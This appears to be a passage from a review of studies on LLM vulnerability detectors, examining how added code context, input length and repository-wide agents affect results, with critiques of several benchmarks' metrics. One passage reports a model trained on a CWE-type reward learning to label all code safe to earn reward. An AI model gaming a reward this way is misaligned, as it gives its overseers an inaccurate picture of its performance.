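| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 237 | 96.8% | 97.7% | 221 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 95.5% | 157 | 99.3% | 96.4% | 140 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6% | 84.2% | 222 | 87.8% | 77.0% | 213 |
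| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73.8% | 54.0% | 237 | 70.6% | 69.2% | 221 |

Three of the study's 12 comparisons show statistically significant differences. Two are the large drop for GPT-4.1 Mini with callees and the drop for GPT-5 Mini with callers. The third is between GPT-4.1 Mini's results with callees and with callers. Lira and colleagues count this third difference as another case where less context did better, but both conditions add context, and in C the prompts with callees were only about 4% longer on average.

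They conclude that related code often makes detection worse. The test can't establish this, because every function in it was vulnerable. A detector that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%, higher than nearly every result in the table. On a balanced set, the same detector would have an accuracy of 50% and an F1 of 0.67. Gemini's perfect score with functions alone may reflect skill or a tendency to call everything vulnerable.

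The drop for GPT-4.1 Mini is just as ambiguous. It flagged 175 of the 237 functions when it saw them alone and 128 when it also saw their callees. Suppose the researchers had also tested the 237 patched versions, and the model had flagged 170 of them without context. The next table shows three invented outcomes for the patched versions with callees:

| Condition | Vulnerable flagged | Patched flagged | Accuracy | Precision |
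|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 175 | 170 | 51% | 51% |
| With callees, better detection | 128 | 85 | 59% | 60% |
| With callees, only more caution | 128 | 123 | 51% | 51% |
| With callees, worse detection | 128 | 150 | 45% | 46% |

All three outcomes fit the published results. In the first, the model uses the callees to dismiss many false suspicions, but also dismisses some real flaws. In the second, it becomes less likely to flag any code, but gets no better or worse at telling the versions apart. The added code impairs detection only in the third.

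Some evidence suggests that the models weren't flagging functions blindly. One practitioner graded nearly a thousand of their explanations against the CVE records, and 93.6% of Claude Haiku's received full marks for correctness and completeness. But these explanations were all for functions shown alone, so the grades don't measure the effect of context. The models may also have seen the CVEs in training, as Lira and colleagues acknowledge. And a model can correctly describe a flaw in the vulnerable version of a function, then report the same flaw in the patched version.

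The study does show that related code can change how readily a model flags code as insecure. When models judge a benchmark, two judges given different amounts of context could therefore report different rates of insecure code, even if they were equally good at recognising it.

### Context built from the cause of the flaw

In *ChainVul*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested both vulnerable and patched versions of the code, and chose the context based on what caused each flaw. Their benchmark has 1,000 vulnerabilities from C and C++ projects. For each one, a language model constructed a root cause chain, which lists the statements that produce the flaw and the conditions under which they do so.

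One chain describes a function that fetches message headers from a news server. The function calls a helper to reserve memory and then uses the memory without checking that it received any. The helper ends the program if the memory runs out, so a null pointer might seem impossible. But if the requested size is zero, the helper returns a null pointer without trying to reserve anything. The chain has three conditions:

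1. The helper returns a null pointer (the source).
2. The calling function stores it in a variable (the propagation).
3. The function uses that variable as if it pointed to memory, at either of two lines (the sink).

Statements in the chain are either key statements, which directly cause the flaw, or supporting statements, which only connect the key ones. Here the key statements are the helper's early return and the two lines that use the pointer.

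To build a chain, the language model reads the CVE's references and starts from the lines that the patch changed. It then uses the analyser Joern to search the project for other statements it needs. It stops when each important function either has a self-explanatory name or has its code in the chain. The context is every function and definition that contains a statement from the chain. The news function has 67 direct callers and callees, but the context needs only one of them, the helper.

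Sun and colleagues checked 100 chains by hand. On average the chains contained 87.8% of the key statements, and the conditions were correct in 98 of them. The context covered more of the key statements, 97.4%, because it includes whole functions, and its median length was about 2,200 tokens. Adding every function within one or two calls, or every patched file, produced a much longer context that missed more of the key statements. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether those longer contexts helped or hurt detection.

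For 59.7% of the vulnerabilities, the chain required code that the patch had not changed. Sun and colleagues call these context-expanded samples. For the rest, the changed code contained the whole chain. The researchers compared the two groups using 300 vulnerabilities and four detectors: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-27B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with and without its thinking mode.

On the context-expanded samples, chain-based context raised F1 by 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points and paired accuracy by 5.9 to 15.8 points, compared with the changed code alone. If the 300 samples had the same proportions as the full benchmark, about 180 were context-expanded, and the smallest gain in paired accuracy is about 11 pairs. That gain alone would be unconvincing, but all four detectors improved.

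Even with the extra code, most detectors scored 5.2 to 11.0 F1 points lower on the expanded samples than on the unexpanded ones. Following a value through several functions is harder than finding a flaw in one place. GPT-5.5 was the exception and did about equally well on both groups. It was also the strongest detector overall, so this gap may shrink as models improve.

The scoring probably inflates the benefit of context. To get credit, a detector's report must mention every key statement and satisfy the chain's conditions. In the news example, one key statement is in the helper. A detector given only the news function could correctly warn that the helper might return a null pointer, but it couldn't cite the line where this happens, so its report would count as a miss. Some of the gain may therefore come from letting detectors cite the required lines rather than from recognizing the flaw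 better.

The judge applying this rule, GPT-5.5, also made many mistakes. It agreed with human assessors on 66% to 78% of reports, depending on the model that wrote them, while accepting any report of a vulnerability agreed with them on only 35% to 58%. Replacing the judge's decisions with human ones for 100 vulnerabilities left the ranking of the four detectors unchanged, but Sun and colleagues don't report whether this changed the estimated benefit of context.

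ChainVul also depends on knowing the answer, since the chain starts from the patch and the CVE. The detector doesn't see either, but it receives a few functions already identified as important. These spare it most of the search, though they can't directly reveal which version is vulnerable, because both versions come with the same context apart from the patch. The result is best read as an estimate of how much detection could improve if the selection of context were nearly perfect.

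### Which flaws need more context?

Sun and colleagues compared types of weakness using GPT-5.5 and the full benchmark. The types that benefited most from related code tended to involve a sequence of operations. In a double free, a program releases the same memory twice, and in a use after free, it uses memory it has already released. Either mistake can be spread over several functions, so detecting it requires finding where each function reserves and releases memory. Detection of infinite loops and uncontrolled recursion also improved, because whether they end can depend on several parts of the program.

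Related code improved detection less for incorrect calculations and injection flaws. An incorrect calculation can often be recognised without seeing other code, and an injection flaw often centres on the one statement that uses the untrusted text. ChainVul contains only C and C++ code, so the finding about injection may not apply to web applications, where another part of the program could have cleaned the text first.

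The tests of CPRVul on double frees are too small to contradict ChainVul, though one appears to. In that test, on 29 functions from TitanVul, CPRVul got 18 right and UniXcoder got 20. The researchers attribute this 7-point gap in accuracy to the difficulty of tracking the order of events. On PrimeVul's 24 double-free functions, CPRVul got three more right than UniXcoder.

CPRVul's largest gain on PrimeVul was in permissions and access control, where accuracy rose from 52% to 79%. That is 13 more correct answers out of 48 functions, which is unlikely to be chance. Context could plausibly help here, since a permission check is often in a caller. But the comparison is again with UniXcoder, so better training could explain the gain just as well.

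### Would a summary of the related code be enough?

A detector may not need the full code of each callee. In CVE-2015-8962, a double free in Linux, a function calls two others. The first releases a request, and the second may release part of the same request again. The first release happens several calls deeper, so including only the direct callees wouldn't reveal it, while including every function on the way would add a lot of irrelevant code.

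*Context-Enhanced Vulnerability Detection Based on Large Language Model* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced called functions with short summaries of how they use basic operations such as reserving and releasing memory. For the example above, the summary states that the first function releases memory on every path and the second on some paths. More detailed versions add the exact conditions, the number of calls or the variables involved.

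DeepSeek-R1's reported F1 was 60.9% without context, 66.2% with the raw code of all callees, and 69.1% with summaries that included conditions and call counts. Context seems to help, and summaries seem to work better than code.

However, the test sets were different. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 44% of the functions were vulnerable in the test without context, 49% in the test with raw callees and 54% in the test with summaries. A detector that flagged everything would have scored as follows:

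| Input | Vulnerable functions | F1 of DeepSeek-R1 | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 44% | 60.9% | 61.4% |
| Raw code of all callees | 49% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Summaries of callees | 54% | 69.1% | 70.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 flagged more than 96% of the vulnerable functions in each test, but it never did better than it would have by flagging every function. The changing mix of functions explains the whole improvement.

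The best evidence for the summaries comes from CodeLLaMA-34b, an older coding model. Its accuracy was 47% with functions alone, 60% with the raw code of all callees, and 63% with summaries of the exact conditions. The improvement over no context is too large to come from the mix of functions. But the 63% was one of the best results among many combinations of models, prompts and summaries, and the same model's accuracy fell to 56% or less with more detailed summaries, so the idea is sensible but still needs a fair test.

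### Can the detector use what it receives?

*VULPO* provides evidence on how much results depend on the detector, because it gave every detector the same context. It collected pairs of vulnerable and patched functions and added the functions within two calls of them, along with type definitions, macros and global variables. A detector got credit for a pair only if it identified the known flaw in the vulnerable version and didn't report it in the patched one.

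Qwen3-4B, a small model, succeeded on 7.5% of its attempts. In 88% of attempts, it failed to report the known flaw in either version. After training on worked explanations, it succeeded 15% of the time. Further training, which rewarded it for giving the right verdict, finding the right lines and explaining the cause, raised its success rate to 22.6%. DeepSeek-V3.1, roughly 150 times the size of Qwen3-4B, reached 22.5% without special training.

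These results agree with the CPRVul ablations. Training tripled the small model's success rate with no change in the amount of context. But when the reward was for only a correct verdict or only a correct CWE type, the model did worse than before the reward training. With the CWE reward, it learned to call everything safe, because recognising safe code was an easier way to earn rewards than naming the right flaw.

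The main comparison in *VULPO* doesn't include a version without context, so it can't show how much the related code contributed. Even with that code, the best detector failed on more than three-quarters of its attempts.

### Why do the results differ?

The next table lists the comparisons according to who or what chose the added code.

| Comparison | How the code was chosen | Safe code in the test? | Result |
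|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, relevant code | From the patch | Yes | Higher F1 for all six trained models when split by date |
| Sun and colleagues | From the patch and CVE | Yes | F1 up by 7.5 to 13.0 points |
| Wen and colleagues, retrieved code | By similarity of text | Yes | Mixed |
| *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, raw code | Callers, callees and global variables, within 1,024 tokens | Yes | Accuracy down by 0.5 to 3.2 points |
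| Lira and colleagues | All direct callers or all direct callees | No | Fewer alarms from some models |

Related code clearly helped only when the researchers used the patch to choose it, which is the main reason the results are less contradictory than they look. ChainVul's news function needs one of its 67 neighbours, and adding all of them tests something very different from adding the right one. The CORRECT framework also gathers context from the lines involved in a known flaw, so it belongs with the first two rows.

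The strength of the detector probably explains part of the remaining difference. In VulEval, relevant code helped GPT-3.5 but not the weaker LLaMA models. In ChainVul, GPT-5.5 was the only detector that handled flaws spread over several functions about as well as local ones. Lira and colleagues also found that adding more code changed the results of Claude Haiku and Gemini less than those of the two GPT models. But their test included only vulnerable functions, so a detector that flags nearly everything would also look stable. Their study is therefore weak evidence that stronger models are less affected by irrelevant code.

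No published comparison combines a strong current model, vulnerable and patched versions of the code, and context chosen without knowledge of the flaw. Adding ordinary callers and callees to the ChainVul tests would come close, if detectors could get credit for a correct explanation without having to cite lines they hadn't seen.

If a task in a benchmark of generated code is based on a known CVE, the designers can use the patch to work out which helpers and callers the judge needs to recognise the original flaw. But if the model introduces a different flaw, no patch shows which code matters. The judge is then in the same position as the detectors that were given retrieved code, and the evidence that such code helps is much weaker.

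## What does input length do to detection?

Adding related code makes a detector's input longer, which can cause problems. If the input is longer than the model can process, some of the code is left out. Even if everything fits, irrelevant code may make the few lines that matter harder to identify. The position of a flaw may also matter, because models don't use every part of a long input equally well. Newer models accept much longer inputs, so fitting the code in is mostly no longer a problem, at least for single functions and files, but a model may still miss a flaw in a file it can process in full.

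### Code that does not fit

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed 72 papers on language models and security that leading conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection, eight used at least one model whose context window, or maximum input, was 512 tokens or less, and one used a model with a window of 1,024. The researchers then measured the vulnerable functions in three popular datasets:

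| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | Over 512 tokens | Over 1,024 tokens | Over 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 12,460 | 41.7% | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 51.8% | 30.8% | 14.5% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 64.9% | 43.2% | 22.6% |
| All three | 37,409 | 50.5% | 29.6% | 13.6% |

A detector can still find the flaw in a truncated function if the flaw comes before the cutoff. In CVE-2014-2669, the line that causes an integer overflow comes after the first 512 tokens, so a 512-token window leaves it out. As a rough estimate, assuming flaws are spread evenly through functions, such a window would leave out the flawed line in more than a third of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions.

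When the patch falls outside the detector's input window, the vulnerable and patched versions of a function become identical inputs. Truncation also harms training, because some functions are labelled "vulnerable" with the vulnerable part missing. The model can fit those labels only by relying on other clues, which may be one reason older detectors learned shortcuts.

Evertz and colleagues found that 24 of the 72 papers definitely or probably cut off some of their input, and only 10 of these discussed it. Current commercial models can process functions of a few thousand tokens, so these findings mainly concern older detectors and small models that people run on their own computers. *Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs* (2026), for example, tested a model with a 4,096-token window and had to leave syntax trees, which are structured descriptions of code,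 out of its test on longer programs because many of them didn't fit. Whole repositories can be too long even for much larger windows.

### Flaws near the end of a file

*Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli, 2025) tested whether models can find a flaw in a complete file. The dataset contained 794 vulnerable files, most in PHP, along with their patched versions. Of the vulnerable files, 543 contained cross-site scripting, 146 SQL injection and 105 path traversal, in which an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach files that should be off limits. The median file size for each type was between 6,000 and 9,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens.

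The study covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two Mixtral models. Each model received a prompt naming a type of weakness and had to copy a line that might contain it, if there was one. A flaw counted as found only if the patch that fixed it had changed the copied line. GPT-4o found 57% of the path traversal flaws, 51% of the SQL injection flaws and 31% of the cross-site scripting flaws.

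For all three types, models were significantly less likely to find a flaw when the file was longer or the flaw was further from the start. These two effects are hard to separate in real files, since a flaw can be 20,000 characters in only if the file is at least that long.

Sovrano and colleagues tested five flaws of each type. They put each flaw in a block of about 500 characters and moved the block in 500-character steps through files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters. They filled the rest of each file with other code from the flaw's original file or project. This produced 530 files for each type, and every model assessed each file five times.

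Both effects remained, and position mattered more than file size. In the two smaller sizes, the wrong lines that models named were spread fairly evenly through the file. In the two larger sizes, they were usually in the first 6,000 characters, a pattern the researchers call "lost in the end". Even the largest files took up only about 5% of GPT-4o's context window, so a model can miss flaws long before its input fills the window.

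The experiment is good evidence that position caused the misses, because each flaw stayed the same while its position changed. But it used only 15 different flaws, so it is less certain how well the result applies to other flaws.

It is also unclear whether the models overlooked the ends of the files. GPT-4o reported a flaw in nearly every file, whether or not it had one. The published scores imply that it flagged 103 of the 105 files with patched path traversal and 145 of the 146 with patched SQL injection. The prompt may have encouraged this, since its only sample answer reported a bug. So for GPT-4o at least, the test mostly measured which line the model would pick.

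A model that picks the first suspicious line will miss a flaw near the end even if it has processed the whole file correctly. The added code came from real web applications, so it may well have contained other suspicious lines. Sovrano and colleagues suggest another explanation, that training has biased models toward finding flaws early in a file. In the real files they collected, most flaws were in the first 10,000 characters. Both explanations fit the results, and asking the models to list every suspicious line would help distinguish them.

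However, such lists would probably be incomplete. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested files with several flaws and found that models tend to stop after reporting a few. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when there was one per file, 55% when there were three and 44% when there were five. Longer files have room for more flaws, so this tendency may explain some of the apparent effect of length.

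### Splitting files into chunks

If long files cause models to miss flaws, shorter inputs should help. Sovrano and colleagues split the vulnerable files into chunks of up to 6,500, 3,000, 1,500 or 500 characters and had the models check each chunk separately. The table shows recall for whole files and for the chunk size that gave the highest recall, with that size in brackets.

| Model | Path traversal | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting |
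|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% → 67% (6,500) | 51% → 65% (1,500) | 31% → 41% (500) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60% → 66% (6,500) | 47% → 63% (500) | 24% → 40% (500) |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% → 53% (1,500) | 47% → 64% (500) | 19% → 38% (500) |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% → 50% (1,500) | 48% → 55% (1,500) | 23% → 28% (1,500) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 48% → 55% (3,000) | 43% → 66% (500) | 24% → 43% (500) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 35% → 43% (500) | 32% → 45% (1,500) | 18% → 31% (500) |

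The researchers give the average gain as 37%. This is relative to the original recall, and amounts to about 12 percentage points.

Some of this gain would occur even if shorter inputs didn't help the models, because splitting a file gives them more guesses. Suppose a 200-line file has two vulnerable lines. A detector that names one line at random will be right 1% of the time. If it names one line at random in each of 20 ten-line chunks, it will include a vulnerable line about 20% of the time. The researchers also chose the best of four chunk sizes using the same files they used to measure the gain, which makes it look slightly larger.

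The extra guesses also produced many false alarms. With GPT-4o's best chunk size for SQL injection, only 24% of its verdicts were correct. Sovrano and colleagues found that most false alarms occurred because the chunk lacked necessary code. For example, every model flagged a line that put a user's input into a database query, although code outside the chunk had already made the input safe. Splitting a file can therefore cause the same problem as judging a function alone. The researchers suggest adding the code that defines and changes each of the chunk's variables, which would help with these types of flaw but possibly not with others.

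### Adding irrelevant code

Mächtle, Loose and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of irrelevant code directly in *Trace Gadgets*, though on a different task. They asked models what a short function would return for a given input, then added more and more unrelated functions to the prompt in random order. None of these functions interacted with the target function, so the correct answer never changed. They used the same 100 target functions for every model.

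Success rates generally fell by around 10 percentage points as the prompts grew. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, the two commercial models, did almost as well with long prompts as with short ones, but the success rate of Phi-4, a small open model, fell from over 70% to around 10%.

GPT-4o therefore handled long inputs here, but it missed flaws late in a file in Sovrano and colleagues' test. The tasks probably explain the difference. Here the prompt identified the function to examine, while a detector given a whole file has to search for the flaw. A benchmark prompt can also identify the new function for the judge, so a judge may handle a long input better than a detector that has to check everything. But real callers and callees interact with the function, which makes them harder to ignore than the unrelated functions here.

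Mächtle and colleagues also developed a way to shorten the input to a detector. Their method follows a path through a Java program from the point where user input enters to a potentially dangerous operation, such as a database command. It then removes statements that don't affect the operation and merges the rest into a single function, called a trace gadget. Each path the program can take becomes a separate gadget.

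One test of trace gadgets used the SQL injection programs in the OWASP Benchmark, a suite for testing security tools. GPT-4o flagged every program as vulnerable when given ordinary functions. With trace gadgets, it still flagged 95% of the vulnerable programs but only 62% of the safe ones. That is a real improvement, although F1 rose only to 0.77, from the roughly 0.71 that flagging every program scores on this test. An older detector, VulDeePecker, also became more selective when trained on gadgets instead of conventional extracts of the relevant code. The share of programs it flagged fell from 96% to 84% among vulnerable programs and from 93% to 68% among safe ones.

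Shorter inputs are unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement. On a similar set of programs, the median function had 178 tokens and the median gadget 118, and GPT-4o can easily process either. The gadgets also include relevant code from other functions and leave out paths that the program can never take. Mächtle and colleagues think leaving out those paths explains much of the improvement, because many apparent flaws in the OWASP programs are on them. Their results support choosing code carefully, but they don't show that shortening the input improves detection by itself.

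### Why did longer functions score better?

*SoK* seems to contradict these findings. Its researchers tested six models (Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o3) on functions in C, C++ and Java. They sorted the functions into four groups by length, from under 30 lines to 90 or more, each with 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions per language. F1 rose with length, and the trend was statistically significant in C and C++. The models were equally likely to flag a vulnerable function whether the flaw was near the start or the end. The researchers suggest that longer functions provide more useful context.

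That is plausible, because extra lines in a function often include the check or variable that determines whether the function is safe. Extra lines in a file are more likely to belong to unrelated functions.

But F1 is a poor measure here because it mostly reflects how often a model flags functions, as Cichoń and Dmitruk found. The models' average F1 was 0.648 in C, 0.661 in C++ and 0.680 in Java, about the same as the 0.667 a model would get by flagging every function. They could have scored higher on longer functions just by flagging more of them.

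Models may be more likely to flag longer functions. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) studied how models respond to code metrics, simple measurements of properties such as size and complexity. A classifier given only these measurements found vulnerabilities about as well as leading language models. When the researchers changed a metric, the models' answers tended to shift by a corresponding amount. If length has this effect, the trend in *SoK* could appear without any improvement in detection.

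A different mix of flaws in longer functions could also raise the score. In C, the models flagged 91% of the functions with resource management errors but only 79% of those with pointer errors. But the length trend was clear in C++ too, where the type of flaw made no significant difference, so the mix is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It also can't explain the decline that Sovrano and colleagues found, because they analysed each type of flaw separately and moved the same flaws to different positions.

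The two studies used mostly different models, but both included versions of GPT-4o, so newer models alone don't explain the disagreement about position. Input size probably explains more of it. A 90-line function has around 1,200 tokens, similar to the smallest files in Sovrano and colleagues' experiment. At that size, the models' wrong answers weren't clearly concentrated at the start of the file either.

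*SoK* also scored models differently, crediting a model for calling a vulnerable function vulnerable, whatever its reason, while Sovrano and colleagues required it to identify a changed line. Under the easier *SoK* rule, a model that flags most functions will score about the same wherever the flaw appears. The *SoK* results are therefore compatible with models missing flaws late in long files, and the paper's F1 trend is weak evidence that longer input helps.

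### Do current models still have these problems?

No one appears to have repeated these experiments with models released in 2026. The finding that models miss flaws near the end of a file is based on models from 2024 or earlier. The experiment with unrelated functions included models up to Claude 3.7, from early 2025, and the newest models in *SoK* are from mid-2025. The closest newer studies show that length and position can still matter, but none isolates their effect on finding vulnerabilities.

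*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compared several tools on real projects. Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, had the highest recall and precision, but the flaws they missed tended to be in longer files than the flaws they found. Two specialised tools that use program analysis to condense the code were largely unaffected by file size. The agents' results don't show that longer input caused the misses, because longer files may also contain harder flaws and an agent doesn't necessarily read a whole file at once.

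*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems, not code. One model, MiMo-v2-Flash, solved 96–98% of problems placed at the end of the input, but only 8% of those placed in the middle of 64,000 tokens that included other problems with solutions. Almost all its wrong answers there were correct answers to one of the other problems. When the surrounding text was neutral, accuracy was no lower in the middle than at the end.

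Position therefore mattered for this model only when the input contained material that it could confuse with the target. A source file with many database queries presents a similar difficulty, though this model did worst when the target was in the middle of the input, not at the end. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) did find that models performed worst at the end when they had to spot harmful sentences in 1,500-token prompts, with a few exceptions for one model. That task is closer to looking for flaws in a file, but the models were older and smaller.

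The clearest comparison on real code involves a single vulnerability. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes using OpenAI's o3 to search for security flaws in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Heelan already knew of a use-after-free flaw there, CVE-2025-37778. With an input focused on the code containing this flaw, o3 found it in 8 of 100 runs, according to the programmer Simon Willison. With a larger input of about 12,000 lines, or 100,000 tokens, o3 found it in only 1 of 100. The difference is probably not due to chance, but another flaw could give a different result.

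With the larger input, o3 also found a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about, CVE-2025-37899. The model was more likely to find the known flaw with the smaller input, but Heelan could choose that input only because he already knew where the flaw was.

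## What happens when a detector can search the whole repository?

In the fixed-context experiments, researchers chose the related code and asked about a single function. A detector with access to the whole repository must select which code to read. In the hardest version of the task, it isn't given a specific function to examine, so it must also locate the flaw.

Researchers usually search a whole repository for flaws with an agent, which is a language model that works in a loop and can use tools, such as a text search or a command that opens a file. It might search a project for code that handles uploads and find a function that doesn't seem to check the length of the data. It then looks up the function's callers. If they all check the length, it searches elsewhere. Otherwise, it reports the location of the flaw and explains its reasoning. The harness is the software that supplies the agent's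 tools and instructions.

An agent's reports are harder to score than yes-or-no answers. As with CORRECT, somebody has to check that a report identifies the right function and gives the right reason. A report that matches no recorded flaw may be a false alarm or a real flaw that nobody had found. Nobody knows how many flaws a large project contains, so researchers can measure recall only on the known ones, which a model may have seen in training.

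### Starting from one changed function

*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) introduces JitVul, a benchmark that gives the detector a repository but tells it which function to judge. JitVul has 879 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, and each function comes with the repository as it stood when that version of the function appeared. The repositories have nearly 3,000 code files on average. A judge of generated code would have a similar task if it could search the project around a new function.

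Yildiz and colleagues compared three kinds of detector. The first received only the function, and the second also received the five callers and callees with the most similar text. The third was an agent that could list a function's callers and callees and open any function's code. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with a basic prompt and with an added instruction to work step by step.

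| Detector | F1, basic | Paired accuracy, basic | F1, step by step | Paired accuracy, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 66.0% | 1.0% | 62.2% | 15.0% |
| Retrieved callers and callees | 63.3% | 1.0% | 62.6% | 18.7% |
| Agent | 57.8% | 17.6% | 58.1% | 19.1% |

The agent ranks last by F1 and first by paired accuracy. As in earlier comparisons, a high F1 mostly came from flagging often. With the basic prompt and no surrounding code, GPT-4o flagged almost every function, while the agent flagged fewer.

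Yildiz and colleagues conclude that fetching code as needed helps the agent tell vulnerable code from patched code. The evidence is weak, because precision stayed around 50% for every detector. A detector with 50% precision on a set of pairs gets exactly as many pairs backwards as it gets right, so most of the agent's gain could come from flagging less often. The best paired accuracy in the main results was 20.2%, for an agent using the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which is below the 25% expected from flipping a coin.

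The agents also searched unevenly. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o-mini used its tools 5.9 times on average for a vulnerable function but 1.8 times for the patched version. When a patch added a check, agents often speculated about problems with it instead of recognising that it fixed the flaw.

Later methods do better on JitVul. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports a 66% relative improvement in paired accuracy over the best earlier method it tested. But every method in that comparison did worse on JitVul, where the prompt included callers and callees, than on PrimeVul, where it contained a single function.

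### Searching whole projects

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* tested detectors that scan a project and report flaws of a given type. It measured recall on 265 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects, then ran the same tools on current versions of 24 projects or parts of projects to see how many warnings were false. The table combines the published results for a traditional static analyser and two coding agents, Codex (using GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 4.6).

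| Tool | Known flaws found | Recall | Warnings on current code | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 165 | 62% | 44 | 20% |
| Claude Code | 192 | 72% | 131 | 79% |
| CodeQL | 37 | 14% | 6,874 | 85% of a sample |

The agents Claude Code and Codex both found several times as many known flaws as CodeQL, although they could have memorized some of them in training, since the flaws were public. On current code, Codex produced the fewest warnings, and its warnings were the most reliable. Claude Code tended to report suspicious code before fully checking it, and used its tools about 21 times per warning, compared with 32 for Codex.

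Codex also labelled the warnings, including its own, as true or false, so the labels could be biased in its favour. The researchers checked 621 of the labels by hand and found 94% correct. They checked up to five true and five false warnings for each tool and repository, which would cover most of Codex's 44, so bias is unlikely to explain its lead.

An agent that can search the whole repository may still overlook the code that matters. In one case, Claude Code wrongly reported a memory leak in a Linux function that reserves memory and can return early without releasing it. The function's caller detects the early return and runs a clean-up function that releases the memory. The agent had access to the caller but didn't account for the clean-up, so it made the same mistake as a detector that had received only the function.

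Whether a CodeQL warning is valid can depend on a project's own conventions. Of CodeQL's 6,874 warnings, 6,345 came from a single multimedia project, and 4,827 of those flagged code that uses a function's result without checking for a null pointer. In that project, those functions never return a null pointer when used as intended, so the callers don't need the check.

The researchers also gave several tools these conventions in advance, as a complete list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, and repeated the test on 50 known memory leaks. Codex's recall rose from 68% to 90%, Claude Code's from 80% to 96%, and CodeQL's from 6% to 56%. In one of the leaks that both agents had originally missed, neither had identified `nlmsg_new` as a function that reserves memory, probably because the file had more than 17,000 lines. A short list helped in such cases even though the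 agents could already open every file. In ordinary use, somebody would have to compile that list.

On average, Codex cost $5.38 and took 15 minutes per project, while Claude Code cost $9.67 and took 13 minutes. That is about $3.70 per warning labelled true for Codex and $8.30 for Claude Code. Some specialised tools cost far more. RepoAudit, which uses language models to follow paths through a program, cost up to $1,248 for a single project, and even with GPT-5.4 it found only two of the 110 known flaws in C and C++.

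### Flaws that break a project's own rules

Unlike a memory leak, a logic vulnerability may involve no recognisable operation, only a failure to follow a rule that the rest of the project follows. *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libvirt, software for managing virtual machines. One function changes how long libvirt waits for a reply from a virtual machine. Similar functions begin by rejecting callers that have read-only access, but this one didn't. Nothing inside the function suggests that the check is missing, so a detector has to learn from the rest of libvirt that read-only callers exist and that they shouldn't be allowed to perform this operation.

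Antaeus is a system that prepares this kind of context before a model judges each function. It works in four main steps:

1. It reduces each function to its name and the names of its callees, and has a model select the functions most likely to matter for security.
2. It collects the code of each selected function's direct callees, along with relevant types, constants and macros. An agent also writes one summary of the whole project, covering its purpose, who can call it, what it needs to protect and where outside data enters.
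3. A model lists the sensitive operations in the function, the conditions that would make each one safe, and whether the code meets them.
4. The system compares each unmet condition with similar operations elsewhere in the project. If most of them lack the same check, it treats this as the project's normal practice and drops the report.

Armillotta and colleagues tested Antaeus on 35 C and C++ repositories, each with a known flaw in access control or information exposure. They counted a flaw as found only if the report identified the right operation and explained the right problem. They ran every condition three times. The next table shows the number of flaws found in at least one run and the average number found per run, which is calculated from the published results.

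| Condition | Found in any run | Average per run | False reports per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, functions alone | 9 | 7.3 | 2,009 |
| Opus 4.7, free search | 5 | 2.3 | 410 |
| Opus 4.7, search with a list of selected functions | 13 | 6.3 | 1,060 |
| Opus 4.7, Antaeus | 20 | 17.3 | 1,732 |
| Opus 4.8, free search | 7 | 4.0 | 240 |
| Opus 4.8, search with a list of selected functions | 9 | 3.7 | 598 |

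Antaeus found more than twice as many flaws as judging functions alone, and made slightly fewer false reports. This is the strongest evidence so far that a capable model benefits from surrounding code chosen without knowledge of the flaw. Tests with parts of the context removed support this conclusion. Antaeus found 13 flaws without the callees and definitions, and 11 without the project summary, which it needed to find the libvirt flaw. The evaluation didn't include the patched versions, so it isn't clear whether Antaeus would stop reporting a flaw once it was fixed.

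The comparison with free search is less reliable. The lowest number of false reports from Opus 4.7 in a free search was zero on each of the first 28 repositories, but above zero on each of the last seven. One run on those 28 repositories may have failed, which would make the model look worse than it is. The results for Opus 4.8 don't have this pattern, and Antaeus found 20 flaws with that model too, while free search found 7.

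Codex with GPT-5.4 found none of the 35 flaws, while Antaeus found 14 with the same model. In the project-scale study, Codex with GPT-5.4 found 62% of the known flaws. Logic vulnerabilities are probably harder to find, but the zero could also reflect how the researchers prompted the agent.

Antaeus made about 87 false reports for each flaw it found. Some of these may be real flaws without a CVE, because the researchers counted every report that didn't match the known flaw as false. Running the model cost about $27 per flaw found, compared with $58 for free search with Opus 4.7 and $4 for functions alone. These figures don't include the time someone would need to read all the reports.

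### Which models benefit from prepared context?

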